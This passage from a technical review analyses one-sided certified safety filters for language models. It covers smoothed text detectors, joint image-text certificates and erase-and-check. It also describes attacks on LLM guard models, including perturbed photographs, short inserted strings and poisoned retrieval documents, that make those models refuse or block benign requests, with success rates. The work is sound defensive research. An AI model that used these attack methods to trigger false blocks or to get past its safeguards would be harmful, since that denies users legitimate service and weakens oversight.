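The paper uses this bound as the threshold, so the filter is defined to flag a prompt whose true score is at least 0.000046. This differs from flagging a prompt whenever any copy looks harmful. An operator never knows the true score and needs a rule for a finite sample, which the paper does not specify.

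An operator could classify 100,000 copies and block the prompt if the detector flags any of them. If a prompt scores exactly 0.000046, the same equation shows that this rule catches it 99 per cent of the time, so the rule would catch any altered version of a certified prompt at least that often. The operator could instead require five flagged copies, since a prompt at the threshold produces 4.6 on average. The table shows how often a prompt would pass under each rule.

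| Share of copies that the detector flags | Passes if one flagged copy blocks it | Passes if five flagged copies block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 90.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| 4.6 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 51% |

Under the first rule, the filter would block nearly two thirds of benign prompts even if the detector erred on only one noisy copy in 100,000, which is excellent by ordinary standards. The second rule solves that problem but weakens the defence, because the last row also describes a certified harmful prompt after the worst possible attack, and about half of such prompts would pass. More copies would better separate benign prompts from attacked harmful ones, but computing time would increase proportionally.

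The paper gives no benign false-positive rate. The detector flagged no copies in the calibration test, but Chen and colleagues used the same prompts to set the threshold, and they warn that this result does not establish a rate for benign prompts in general. To keep false positives low, they instructed the detector to label unclear requests as safe, and they decided against Llama-3 Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, because it had a higher false-positive rate in their tests. Benign questions about medicine, chemistry or computer security are more likely to produce an occasional flagged copy than the ordinary chat questions in the calibration test.

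Some false positives follow from the certificate itself. In one of the paper's examples, the step that restores damaged text changed a request to "hack into" a corporate network to "log into" one. If each verb is a single token, the two prompts are one replacement apart, and masking the verb makes them identical. A filter that certifies the first prompt against one replacement must therefore also flag the second.

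### Radii on 50 harmful prompts

The main results use 50 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of short harmful requests. The attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the prompt, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The table gives the mean certified radius in tokens.

| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

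A radius of two tokens is substantial for requests this short, because two or three changes can remove the harm. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues estimated the smallest number of tokens whose removal would eliminate its harmful meaning. Subtracting one gives the largest radius at which every altered version is still harmful, which averaged 2.12. GPT-4o's radius of 2.02 is close to that limit. The researchers made these estimates themselves, and no second group of annotators checked them.

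A larger radius is not necessarily an improvement. With Llama-3-8B as the detector, the mean radius for masking rose from 1.82 to 2.76 when GPT-4o filled in the masked words instead of the language model used in the main tests. The new radius is above the estimated limit, likely because GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful request from context even when its key words are masked. For some prompts, the certificate then covers versions that the annotators would no longer call harmful, and the filter has to block those too.

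The confidence level also applies to each prompt separately. With a 1 per cent chance of error per prompt, a set of 50 certificates could contain up to 0.5 wrong ones on average.

A second test more closely resembles attacks that append text to a request. The filter leaves the first ten tokens untouched, appends 20 copies of a padding string, and adds noise to everything after the tenth token. The certificate covers replacements in that region, but not changes to the first ten tokens. For Llama-3-8B at $\beta = 0.25$, the mean radius was 6.57 with masking and 6.41 with random replacement. These figures count replaced tokens in the padded region, so they do not mean that the filter withstands every six-token suffix.

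The radii are larger because the start of the request is always readable, which lets the filter mask much more of the rest.

| Masking probability | Largest possible radius | Mean certified radius, masking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 |

In every row, the mean is close to the largest radius that the threshold and sample size allow, so a better detector would barely increase it. The mean also came close to its limit when Chen and colleagues wrote each request five times in a row and allowed replacements anywhere. At $\beta = 0.25$, the mean radius with masking rose from 1.44 to 6.84, again just below seven, because the detector could usually recognize the request from one of the repetitions.

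### The cost of a million copies

Certifying the full set of configurations took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors, or roughly 2,700 processor-hours. Each configuration used only 50 prompts, with a million copies of each. Much of this computation may have been unnecessary, because 100,000 copies gave the same mean radii in six configurations that the paper examines more closely. With 10,000 copies, the mean radius for masking fell from 1.64 to 1.39.

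As with smoothed image filters, an operator would have to repeat the sampling for every prompt. If one flagged copy is enough to flag the prompt, the filter can stop at the first one it finds, which for a harmful prompt will often be the first copy it checks. A benign prompt passes only after the filter has checked all 100,000 copies and flagged none, so legitimate users would wait longest. At the fastest speed reported for a similar method, 44 seconds for 10,000 copies, one benign prompt would take more than seven minutes.

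Erase-and-check, a procedure by Kumar and colleagues, applies a similar rule to a fixed list of shortened prompts instead of a random sample. Chen and colleagues treat it as a limiting case of smoothing, with a threshold so low that one harmful copy is enough to block the prompt. Because the list includes the attacker's original prompt, the proof doesn't have to assume a worst-case detector, and the certified harmful rate does not fall as the attacker's budget grows. The list has 21 entries if the attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, but 251,176 if the attacker can insert up to four tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt is 50 tokens long. The guarantee covers added tokens but not replaced ones. It also requires the filter to block a harmful request that ends with an instruction not to answer it, which Chen and colleagues think a reader could reasonably consider benign.

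### Changing the text and the image together

Some filters have to judge text and images together, because a harmless caption and a harmless photograph can combine into a hateful message. Separate certificates for the text and the image do not protect such a filter, because an attacker could alter both within their certified limits and still change the joint verdict.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* certifies both at once by adding Gaussian noise to the image and corrupting the text. With masking, the guaranteed score after $d$ replaced tokens and an image change of Euclidean length $r$ is

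$$\beta^d\, \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(x) - (1 - \beta^d)}{\beta^d}\right) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the image noise. The fraction inside the formula is the share of flagged copies left among those that hide every replaced token, and the image attack then reduces that share in the same way as in ordinary Gaussian smoothing.

Suppose the detector flags 99 per cent of copies, with $\beta = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$. At the threshold of 0.000046, which this paper takes from Chen and colleagues, the certified image radius is 3.12 if the text is unchanged. It falls to 2.66 with one replaced token, 2.09 with two and 1.20 with three, and there is no certificate with four. At a threshold of one half, the image radius would be 1.16 with unchanged text, and there would be no certificate with even one replaced token.

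The experiments used LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier for images and text, on 400 examples adapted from a collection of hateful memes. LLaVA-Guard labels each text and each image safe on its own, but labels the pair unsafe. The researchers used random replacement for the text and 10,000 copies per example, and they assumed an attacker who appends tokens. The table gives average certified sizes.

| Method | Image radius | Appended tokens |
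|---|---|---|
| Image noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The image radius for the combined method holds even with one appended token. The averages come from the 100 examples on which at least one method certified something, so they overstate how well the method works on the full set. With three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, the filter certified 38 per cent of the examples at $\sigma = 0.5$. With five or more tokens, it certified almost none. When the attacker could replace any token in the text, the average text budget of the combined method was only 0.33.

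The paper reports how much the noise lowers accuracy, but apparently only for harmful examples, because the accuracy without noise is 100 per cent on a set chosen for its unsafe verdicts. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy fell to 34 per cent when the filter corrupted the whole text and to 94 per cent when it corrupted only the appended part. The paper gives no false-positive rate for benign pairs, so the effect of the low threshold on them is also unknown here.

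The paper also compares against an older method that shows the classifier random parts of the text and image. It reports that none of 100 examples exceeded the certification threshold when the classifier saw half of each input. However, the average harmful score in that test was 0.12, which is impossible if every score was below 0.000046. The threshold for the older method was apparently much higher, perhaps 0.5, so its failure may be due more to the threshold than to the method.

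Certifying one example for every combination of text and image budgets took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes. Running LLaVA-Guard took nearly all of this time, and computing the certificate took less than a second.

### What a limit on edits leaves out

All these certificates count edits, but the number of edits is a poor measure of whether two prompts mean the same thing. A paraphrase of a harmful prompt can use entirely different words and will usually differ from the original by far more than two tokens, so the original's certificate does not cover it. The detector may still recognize the paraphrase, which could then have its own certificate. Conversely, replacing one verb can make a harmful request harmless while staying well inside the certified radius.

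The replacement certificates also do not cover insertions and deletions in the middle of a prompt. Inserting one token near the beginning moves every later token by one position, so a method that compares prompts position by position may count dozens of changes. Chen and colleagues suggest extending the certificate with noise that inserts and deletes tokens, but they have not worked out the proof.

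Long, natural-looking prompts are another weakness. Chen and colleagues also used their method of corrupting and restoring text to protect language models directly, without a separate detector. Against one attack of this kind, Vicuna-7B refused 66 per cent of harmful requests with no defence, 30 per cent with masking and 16 per cent with random replacement. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate also fell, from 86 per cent to around 70 per cent. They measured refusals roughly, by checking responses for any of several stock phrases, but the drop for Vicuna is too large to dismiss. For this attack, the smoothing seems to have damaged the model's ability to recognize harm.

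*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from benign ones. The models themselves can still understand and act on these prompts. The theorem does not show that the filters in use today fail in this way.

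The theorem is compatible with the certificates, which start from harmful prompts that the detector already flags. A detector that cannot recognize a harmful request in the intact prompt is unlikely to recognize it in a copy with a tenth of the tokens missing, so smoothing offers little help. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot guarantee safety by themselves, and that judgement about harm has to be part of the model.

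## Attacks that make benign inputs look harmful

A one-sided certificate offers no protection when an attacker alters a benign input so that the filter blocks it. Since 2024, several studies have shown that attackers can do this to the safety filters of language models. These studies all tested filters without certificates, so they do not show whether a one-sided design makes a filter more vulnerable to this attack.

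### Harmless photographs that guard models block

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. They studied guard models, which screen a request before the main model answers it, on requests that combine an image with text. In their scenario, a competitor or another malicious party publishes harmless photographs with changes meant to be too small to notice. When a user uploads one to an image-editing service, for example, the service's guard model blocks the request. The attacker has full access to the guard model, which is realistic when its developer has published the weights, but cannot control what the user writes.

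Shi and colleagues took 100 images from each of two collections of questions about photographs, TextVQA and VQAv2. The table gives the attack's success rates on TextVQA. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 in the first three columns of figures and by up to 16/255 in the last.

| Guard model | Prompts used to prepare the attack | Generic questions | Realistic requests | Realistic requests, 16/255 |
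|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-Vision | 98.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 96.7% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 94.8% | 77.5% | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 92.5% | 66.8% | 70.4% | 75.6% |

The realistic requests are the best guide to actual use, because the attacker has not seen them. On VQAv2, the attack's success rates on them were between 72.8 and 80.5 per cent at the smaller budget. The guard models blocked at most 0.4 per cent of the unaltered inputs, partly because Shi and colleagues had removed images that Llama-Guard-3-Vision flagged and replaced prompts that caused false alarms on clean images.

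The attacker could also choose the label the guard model assigned, such as violent crime or sexual content, and 76.7 to 80.6 per cent of altered images received the intended one. A false label of this kind could do more harm than a refusal if the service penalizes users for serious violations. However, images altered for one guard model succeeded against the others only 0.7 to 3.7 per cent of the time.

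*Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, used altered images to make four open multimodal models themselves refuse safe requests. When the attacker did not know the user's question, average refusal rates ranged from 81 to 93 per cent. The refusals often continued when the user asked something unrelated to the image, because the image stayed in the conversation. Models that the attacker had not targeted almost never refused, but in a small test a single set of images caused refusal rates of 80 to 90 per cent on three targeted models.

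### Short texts and poisoned search results

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested attacks that insert a short text into the template that a user's software adds to every prompt. The table shows the share of safe prompts that the safeguard then rejected, averaged over 20 repetitions of each attack. Llama Guard is a series of separate guard models from Meta, while the other three are general language models with built-in refusals.

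| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Text at the end | Text at the start | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Full | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | Full | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
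| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The inserted texts averaged between 11 and 56 characters. Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable than the first. GPT-4o rejected far fewer prompts, but it was tested only against the weaker attack, so the table doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker with full access. Texts prepared for Llama Guard 3 worked on 65.8 per cent of prompts with Llama Guard 2 and on 0.7 per cent with GPT-4o.

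An attacker may not need access to the user's software. Many assistants look up documents in a database and give them to a language model with the user's question. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) added documents containing openly harmful requests to such databases, as an attacker might do by editing a Wikipedia page. They counted how often the system then failed to answer legitimate questions it had answered before.

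The attack added one document per question and used no knowledge of the search system. On one set of questions, it stopped between 64.7 and 97.1 per cent of answers, depending on which of eight language models was answering. On two other sets, the ranges were 25.4 to 68.7 per cent and 24.6 to 64.6 per cent. For GPT-4, the rates on the three sets were 79.3, 25.4 and 24.6 per cent.

Some of these failures may have little to do with safety, because the count includes answers such as "I don't know", which the models had instructions to give when unsure. For comparison, Suo and colleagues added documents that contained no harmful request but suggested that no answer was available. On the first set of questions, these documents stopped 1.6 per cent of GPT-4's answers and 75.2 per cent of the smallest Llama 2 model's. The harmful request therefore explains nearly all of the effect on GPT-4 but perhaps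 only a small part of the effect on the Llama 2 model.

These attacks differ in whether the filter is wrong to block the input. An altered photograph of a dog is still harmless, so blocking it is clearly an error. A request that includes a document asking for bomb-making instructions does contain harmful text, although the user did not write it. A filter that can only block or pass the whole request must either block a legitimate user or pass the harmful text.

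### Who gains from a false alarm

Kumar and colleagues argue that users have no reason to get their own requests refused. This is convincing when one person writes the whole input and nobody else can change it, as with a question typed into a chat window. The sender may still trigger a false alarm by accident, but the ordinary benign pass rate already measures how often that happens.

The argument fails when the input contains material from someone other than the user. In the photograph attack, the user uploaded the image with an innocent request, but a stranger had altered the pixels. Attackers can also alter downloaded templates, retrieved web pages and outside components in a program. The same assistant may both answer typed questions and read web pages, so the operator has to check the one-way assumption separately for each part of the input.

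Competitors have the clearest motive. Shao and colleagues assume that the attacker is a rival model provider who wants to frustrate the targeted model's users. The altered images rarely affect other models, which helps this attacker because the rival's own product keeps working. Pfrommer and colleagues list malicious network traffic filtering as a one-sided application, but Barreno and colleagues describe a merchant who tries to get such a filter to block a competitor's sales traffic. The assumption that attackers only try to make harmful inputs look benign may be true of a spammer or an intruder but false of others who can reach the same filter.

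An attacker might also cause false alarms to get the filter weakened. Shi and colleagues warn that frustrated users may disable safety mechanisms. An operator could also respond to complaints by raising the threshold, which would reduce the certified protection against harmful inputs even though the attack used only benign inputs, which the certificate doesn't cover. This motive is plausible, but none of these studies tested how users or operators respond.

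Zhang, Xiong and Mao list software vulnerabilities, phishing, compromised parts of an agent system and insiders as ways an attacker could alter a user's template or the model. Someone with that much access could often do worse than trigger a filter, although Zhang et al. argue that false alarms are harder to notice than shutting the software down. Publishing an image or editing a web page requires much less access, so those routes seem more concerning for a public service.

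### Whether one-sided designs increase the exposure

Monotone detectors are more exposed to these attacks because adding content can never lower their score, so benign content cannot offset suspicious content. The signed backup program from the five-feature example scores 4.5 in a monotone detector that flags at 5. If a supplier's component makes the program look packed, its score rises by 1.0 and the detector blocks it. The same change raises the ordinary detector's score from 0.5 to 1.5, well below its threshold of 3. Deleting features cannot raise a monotone detector's score, so benign files are protected against removals, but not against an attacker who adds content.

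The test by Suo and colleagues is the closest evidence, although the language models it used were not monotone. On one set of questions, GPT-4 failed to answer only 26.8 per cent of the time when the search had returned a harmful document. By definition, a monotone filter that flags the document by itself must also flag every request that includes it, but nobody appears to have tested this on benign requests.

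The erase-and-check procedure of Kumar and colleagues has a similar weakness. It runs an existing filter on the full prompt as well as on shortened versions, so any addition that makes the filter block a benign prompt also makes the procedure block it. The shortened versions give the attacker more chances to succeed.

The smoothed detector of Chen and colleagues is vulnerable to these attacks because its threshold is low. Suppose an attacker replaces one token in a benign prompt and the filter masks each token with probability 0.1. The new token is visible in 90 per cent of the copies. The detector has to flag only about one in 20,000 of those copies to reach the threshold of 0.000046, compared with 56 per cent of them under a majority vote.

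Shao and colleagues found that adding enough random noise to altered images reduced refusals to nearly zero, which is still too high for a filter that blocks an input when five copies in 100,000 look harmful. Noise might therefore protect benign inputs under a majority vote but not under this low threshold. This is an inference from the decision rule, since Chen and colleagues did not attack benign prompts.

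If the benign row of the cost matrix is set to zero, training does not push the filter to keep its score stable around benign inputs. In the ten-feature example, at the same certified harmful rate, the one-sided filter passes more benign inputs than the symmetric one when nobody attacks them, but fewer when an attacker alters all of them. It passes more overall if attackers alter fewer than about 38 per cent of them. That figure comes from invented data, but the same calculation would be useful for a real filter.

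A convex design has no such built-in bias towards false alarms. It lacks a proof for benign inputs, but they aren't necessarily easier to attack than in another network. Because a convex score rises at least as fast as its tangent, the tangent gives an upper limit on the distance to the nearest successful attack. In the circular example, the radius formula gives 0.106 at the benign point $(0.9, 0)$, so an attack must exist within that distance. The defender could use this limit to find the most fragile benign inputs in a test set. Testing whether convex networks have more fragile benign inputs than other networks would require attacking benign inputs in both and comparing the results.

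Shi and colleagues call for guarantees in both directions, but current symmetric certificates would probably not have stopped their attack. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 12.2. The average certified image radius for the smoothed LLaVA-Guard filter was 3.99, even with a threshold that favoured harmful inputs. A defender who gives up the benign guarantee therefore loses little protection against attacks of this size, which the harmful guarantee would not cover either.

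### Giving the reverse direction a small cost

A defender can put a small cost on the benign-to-harmful direction instead of ignoring it. The ten-feature example shows the effect of choosing the weights as though an attacker could shift benign inputs by only part of the full budget of 0.5. All four filters in the table certify 90 per cent of harmful inputs. The last column assumes an attacker uses the full budget on every benign input.

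| Benign budget assumed in the design | Benign pass rate, no attack | Benign pass rate, all attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-sided) | 85.3% | 44.1% |
| 0.125 | 84.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.25 | 83.0% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 (symmetric) | 76.4% | 58.6% |

The first step lowers the ordinary benign pass rate by 0.4 percentage points and recovers 4.7 points under attack, while the last step lowers the ordinary rate by 6.6 points and recovers 4.8. A real filter may have a different trade-off, but the example suggests that a defender should try values between zero and full protection.

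With convex relaxation, this approach requires bounds for benign training data too, so training takes longer than for a strictly one-sided filter. Xin and colleagues' skin-lesion test came close to this approach by using a ten-to-one cost ratio, but they do not seem to report how many benign lesions had a certificate. The approach is impossible for monotone detectors that must withstand unlimited additions, and it would require much heavier masking in the smoothed text detector.

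### Checking flagged inputs again

An operator can send flagged inputs to a person or a second filter instead of blocking them. The low transfer rates in the image attack suggest that a different guard model would clear most of the altered photographs. A second filter would offer less protection if the attacker knew both models, since Shao and colleagues were able to target three models at once.

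A second filter that can release inputs also changes the guarantee for harmful inputs. The first filter's certificate then proves only that an altered harmful input will reach the second check. Proving that the system blocks that input requires a certificate for the second check too. If a person does the second check, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement.

An attacker can increase the time and money spent on human review. Suppose a service receives a million benign requests a day, and its filter wrongly flags 2 per cent of them and sends those 20,000 to reviewers. If 1 per cent of the requests contain altered images and 80 per cent of those attacks succeed, reviewers receive about 8,000 more. Attackers can overload automated checks too. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that make reasoning-based guardrails produce very long chains of reasoning,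 so a slow second check needs a limit on the computation it uses for each input.

### Cleaning inputs and limiting who can alter them

Services can process images to disrupt the attacker's changes before the images reach the filter. In tests by Shi and colleagues, this reduced the attack's success rate against Llama-Guard-3-Vision from 78.4 per cent to 71.2 per cent with JPEG compression, 67.0 per cent with blurring and 61.4 per cent with average smoothing. Shao and colleagues brought refusals close to zero with stronger methods, but these reduced the model's accuracy on clean images. Random noise lowered it from 92 to about 80 per cent, while purifying images with a generative model lowered it to 78 per cent and added 13 per cent to the running time. Training on altered images still left refusal rates of around 60 per cent and reduced accuracy.

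Zhang, Xiong and Mao report even worse side effects for two defences against text attacks. On ordinary data, the safeguards' detection rate for harmful prompts fell below 30 per cent and their false-positive rate rose above 10 per cent. The attacks still succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time.

Limiting who can alter the content avoids these losses in accuracy. An operator can protect prompt templates with digital signatures, restrict who may edit a database and accept images only from trusted sources. These restrictions reduce convenience and coverage, since an assistant that reads only approved pages can answer fewer questions. Trust is also hard to define. Shao and colleagues point out that a large technology company may seem a reliable source of images but also compete in the market for models.

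When a system retrieves documents from a database, the operator could screen each one separately, discard those that are flagged, and answer the question with the rest. This would remove the main weakness of a monotone filter in this setting, because one harmful document would no longer block the whole request. But with five retrieved documents, the filter would have to run six times instead of once. It could also miss harm that appears only when the parts are read together, and it would discard legitimate documents about dangerous subjects.

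Suo and colleagues found that a language model assigned unusually low probability to the wording of their added documents. A filter based on that measure might remove these documents, but the researchers did not report how many ordinary documents it would also remove, and they expect better-written attacks to be harder to spot. Other simple defences failed. Rewording the user's question raised the attack's success rate with GPT-3.5 from 94.7 to 97.1 per cent, removing exact duplicates left it unchanged, and retrieving more documents increased it.

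## How much accuracy and speed the cases recover

The published cases use different data, budgets and baselines, so no single figure describes how much accuracy one-sided certificates recover. Each arrow in the table points from the baseline's result to the one-sided method's. The last column gives the work needed to filter one input, not to certify it.

| Case and protected change | Perturbation budget | Baseline | Clean accuracy | Benign pass rate | Certified harmful rate | Work per input |
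|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation, animal to vehicle | 2/255 per pixel value | Symmetric training, same network | 68.2% → 73.4% | Not reported | 83.3% → 92.6% | One pass |
| Image smoothing, cat to any other class | Euclidean distance 0.5 | Symmetric smoothing (MACER) | 65.9% → 67.5% | At most 98.5% → at most 95.1% | 27.3% → 54.8% | Many noisy copies, like the baseline |
| Image smoothing, malignant lesion to benign | Euclidean distance 0.5 | Symmetric smoothing (MACER) | 82.7% → 83.2% | 95% → 92% (derived) | 21.1% → 34.4% | Many noisy copies, like the baseline |
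| Feature-convex network, cat to dog | Distance in three norms | Gaussian smoothing | 65.0% → 68.0% | 65.0% → 68.0% | Varies with norm and radius | One pass instead of many |
| Monotone detector, Windows malware to benign | Any number of additions | Ordinary detector | Not reported | 99.1% → 99.0% | None → 61.9% | One pass |
| Erase-and-check with Llama 2, harmful prompt to safe | 20 tokens added at the end | Same filter used alone | Not reported | 97% with the procedure | None → 92% | Up to 21 passes |
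| Smoothed text detector, harmful prompt to safe | One replaced token | Same detector, majority vote | Not reported | Not reported | 0% → at least 89% | About 100,000 noisy copies |

The rows for the monotone detector and erase-and-check use uncertified baselines, so they show how much performance is lost by adding a certificate, not how much a defender recovers by dropping the benign guarantee. In the text-detector row, only the threshold differs from the baseline. The convex-relaxation, image-smoothing and feature-convex rows use symmetrically certified baselines, with clean accuracy 0.5 to 5.2 percentage points above them.

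The feature-convex network's gain of 3 points could be due to chance. Pfrommer and colleagues evaluated each method on the first 1,000 test images, so a difference between two methods at this accuracy has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4 points. The choice of baseline also matters, because the symmetric Cayley network was 8.1 points more accurate than the feature-convex one, well outside that margin. The convex-relaxation result comes from 10,000 test images and has a margin of 1.3 points, so its 5.2-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it is unclear how much of that gain came from the extra accuracy term in the loss.

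### Gains spent on certificates instead of accuracy

Accuracy changed little partly because of how the researchers selected their networks. Xin and colleagues chose settings that gave a high certified share while keeping accuracy comparable to that of the symmetric baselines, so most of any improvement appears as more certified inputs. The cap on classification error that Zhang and Evans used has the same effect. When dogs were the protected class in the convex-relaxation tests, for example, the certified share rose from 42.8 to 71.1 per cent, while accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

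An operator who already has enough certified inputs would want to know how much accuracy rises at a fixed certified share. The appendix to the smoothing paper allows a rough estimate for cats. With both training weights at 1, Margin-CS certified 22 per cent of cats at an overall accuracy of 69 per cent, while ordinary noise training certified 22.3 per cent at 65.4 per cent accuracy. Margin-CS was therefore 3 to 4 points more accurate at nearly the same certified share.

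That gain may not come from one-sidedness. At this setting, the robustness term weights cats and other images equally and differs only in the threshold at which it stops enlarging their radii. A symmetric loss with a similarly small weight might perform equally well. Xin and colleagues tuned the weights of their own method but left MACER's at its default, so their results don't rule this out.

### Five sources of gain

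An improvement in a published table can come from how the evaluator counts, the certificate, the classifier or the computation. A two-class filter can benefit from all four, except that it cannot get a larger certificate from harmless wrong verdicts.

| Source of gain | Example | Possible with two classes? |
|---|---|---|
| Benign inputs count as correct without a proof | The one-score filter's benign figure rises from 84.1% to 93.3% with the same verdicts | Yes, but users see no difference |
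| Some wrong verdicts are harmless, so certificates are larger | With ordinary noise training, certified cats rise from 22.3% to 50.4% when only "dog" is costly | No |
| Training favours the protected class | Certified cats rise from 27.3% to 54.8% when every wrong verdict is costly | Yes |
| The architecture certifies only one class | Monotone detectors withstand unlimited additions | Yes |
| Certificates take less computation | The feature-convex network certifies an image in 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.78 seconds for smoothing | Yes |

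Each study in the cross-case table used the same accuracy measure for both methods, so differences in measurement do not explain any of the accuracy changes. Xin and colleagues' term "certified overall accuracy" can still mislead, because an image needs only a radius above zero to count, which makes the figure in effect ordinary accuracy. Comparing it with a symmetric method's accuracy at a radius of 0.5 would show a large gain that users would not notice.

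The share of images that can be certified depends on how many misclassifications count as harmful. Xin and colleagues tested this with images of gas pumps from Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily recognized classes. With ordinary noise training, 64.6 per cent of the images were certified against all nine other classes. Narrowing the requirement to "church" alone raised this by 23.9 points to 88.5 per cent, and Margin-CS training added another 6.2 points.

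In the task with nine costly verdicts, the closest to a two-class filter, Margin-CS raised the certified share from 64.6 to 81.1 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 80.3 to 79.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller budget of 0.25, it certified 68.8 per cent of cats, compared with 47.5 per cent for MACER, and accuracy fell from 80.8 to 80.4 per cent. Retraining can thus protect many more inputs of the sensitive class, but it did not recover overall accuracy in these results.

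Chen and colleagues used a low threshold for their smoothed text detector. That threshold is not one of the five sources, because it only moves the filter along its trade-off curve.

### How overall accuracy hides blocked benign inputs

Suppose a developer compares two filters on a test set in which half the inputs are harmful. Filter A detects 90 per cent of harmful inputs and passes 99 per cent of benign ones. Filter B detects 96 per cent and passes 95 per cent. The developer then deploys them on a service that receives a million requests a day, 1 per cent of them harmful.

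| Filter | Accuracy on the test set | Accuracy on the service | Benign requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.5% | 98.9% | 9,900 |
| B | 95.5% | 95.0% | 49,500 |

Filter B looks better in testing but blocks five times as many benign requests. These requests carry half of the weight in the test set but make up 99 per cent of the service's traffic.

When benign inputs dominate the test set, accuracy can instead hide a failure to detect harm. In the skin-lesion test, SmoothMix, a symmetric smoothing method, and Margin-CS had accuracies of 83.1 and 83.2 per cent, although they suit very different uses. SmoothMix detected 0.8 per cent of malignant lesions, while Margin-CS detected 41.3 per cent. The published precision implies that SmoothMix passed more than 99 per cent of benign lesions and Margin-CS about 92 per cent.

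The benign pass rates in the image cases are also below the 99 per cent target set for the Windows malware detectors. Raising a benign pass rate from 65 to 68 per cent would make little difference to an operator with such a target. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent is smaller in percentage points, but it removes nine out of ten false alarms.

### An experiment that would isolate the benefit

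A clean test would train every version of the filter on the same data, with the same architecture and the same number of tuning runs. The loss that Zhang and Evans used is convenient for this, because the cost matrix can switch each guarantee on or off. The test needs three main versions:

- The uncertified filter has zeros throughout the cost matrix, so only ordinary accuracy matters in training.
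- The symmetric filter has a cost of 1 for changes in both directions.
- The one-sided filter has a cost of 1 for changes from harmful to benign and 0 for the reverse.

All three versions keep the ordinary accuracy term, and the developer tunes the weight of the robustness term over the same range for both certified filters. This removes the main ambiguity in the convex-relaxation results. A useful fourth version would be the baseline from the worked example, the half-budget symmetric filter with a lowered threshold.

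The developer would then adjust each certified filter's threshold on held-out data to reach certified harmful rates of, say, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and measure benign pass rates on a separate test set. The uncertified filter will probably have almost no certificates, so its threshold should give the same detection rate on unaltered harmful inputs. If $b$ is the benign pass rate, the share of the lost accuracy that the one-sided filter recovers is

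$$\frac{b_{\text{one-sided}} - b_{\text{symmetric}}}{b_{\text{uncertified}} - b_{\text{symmetric}}}.$$

In the ten-feature example, this fraction is about 39 per cent. When symmetric certification reduces accuracy only slightly, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction is unstable, so the three pass rates should appear alongside it.

An operator with a strict limit on false alarms would also want to fix the benign pass rate at 99 and 99.9 per cent and measure the certified harmful rate. The test should cover several budgets, because Zhang and Evans found that their method's advantage in certified inputs grew with the budget over the range they tried, whereas the benign gain in the ten-feature example shrank at large budgets.

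This design cannot hold the architecture fixed for a convex network or a monotone detector, because the architecture provides the certificate. The developer could instead give each kind of filter the same computing budget for training and tuning, and compare the best of each kind. The feature-convex study used unequal training budgets. Pfrommer and colleagues list 1,200 passes through the cats-and-dogs data for the Gaussian smoothing baseline and 150 for their own network, because networks that train on noisy images learn more slowly.

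### How many inputs the comparison needs

Measuring small differences in benign pass rate requires large test sets. Suppose one filter blocks 3 per cent of benign inputs and another blocks 2 per cent, with 2 per cent of inputs blocked only by the first and 1 per cent only by the second. Estimating the 1-point difference to within half a point, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 4,600 benign inputs if both filters are tested on the same ones, or about 7,500 per filter if each is tested on a separate sample.

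The harmful inputs also affect precision, because they determine the threshold. With 1,000 harmful inputs, a certified harmful rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.9 points. In the ten-feature example, an error of that size moves the one-sided filter's benign pass rate by 2 to 3 points, more than the difference the developer wants to detect. Using the same harmful inputs for all the filters cancels some, but not all, of this error.

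Chen and colleagues tested each detector on only 50 harmful prompts. If 45 of them had a certificate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the certified harmful rate would run from 78 to 97 per cent. That is precise enough to show that the method works on many short requests, but not to compare two similar detectors.

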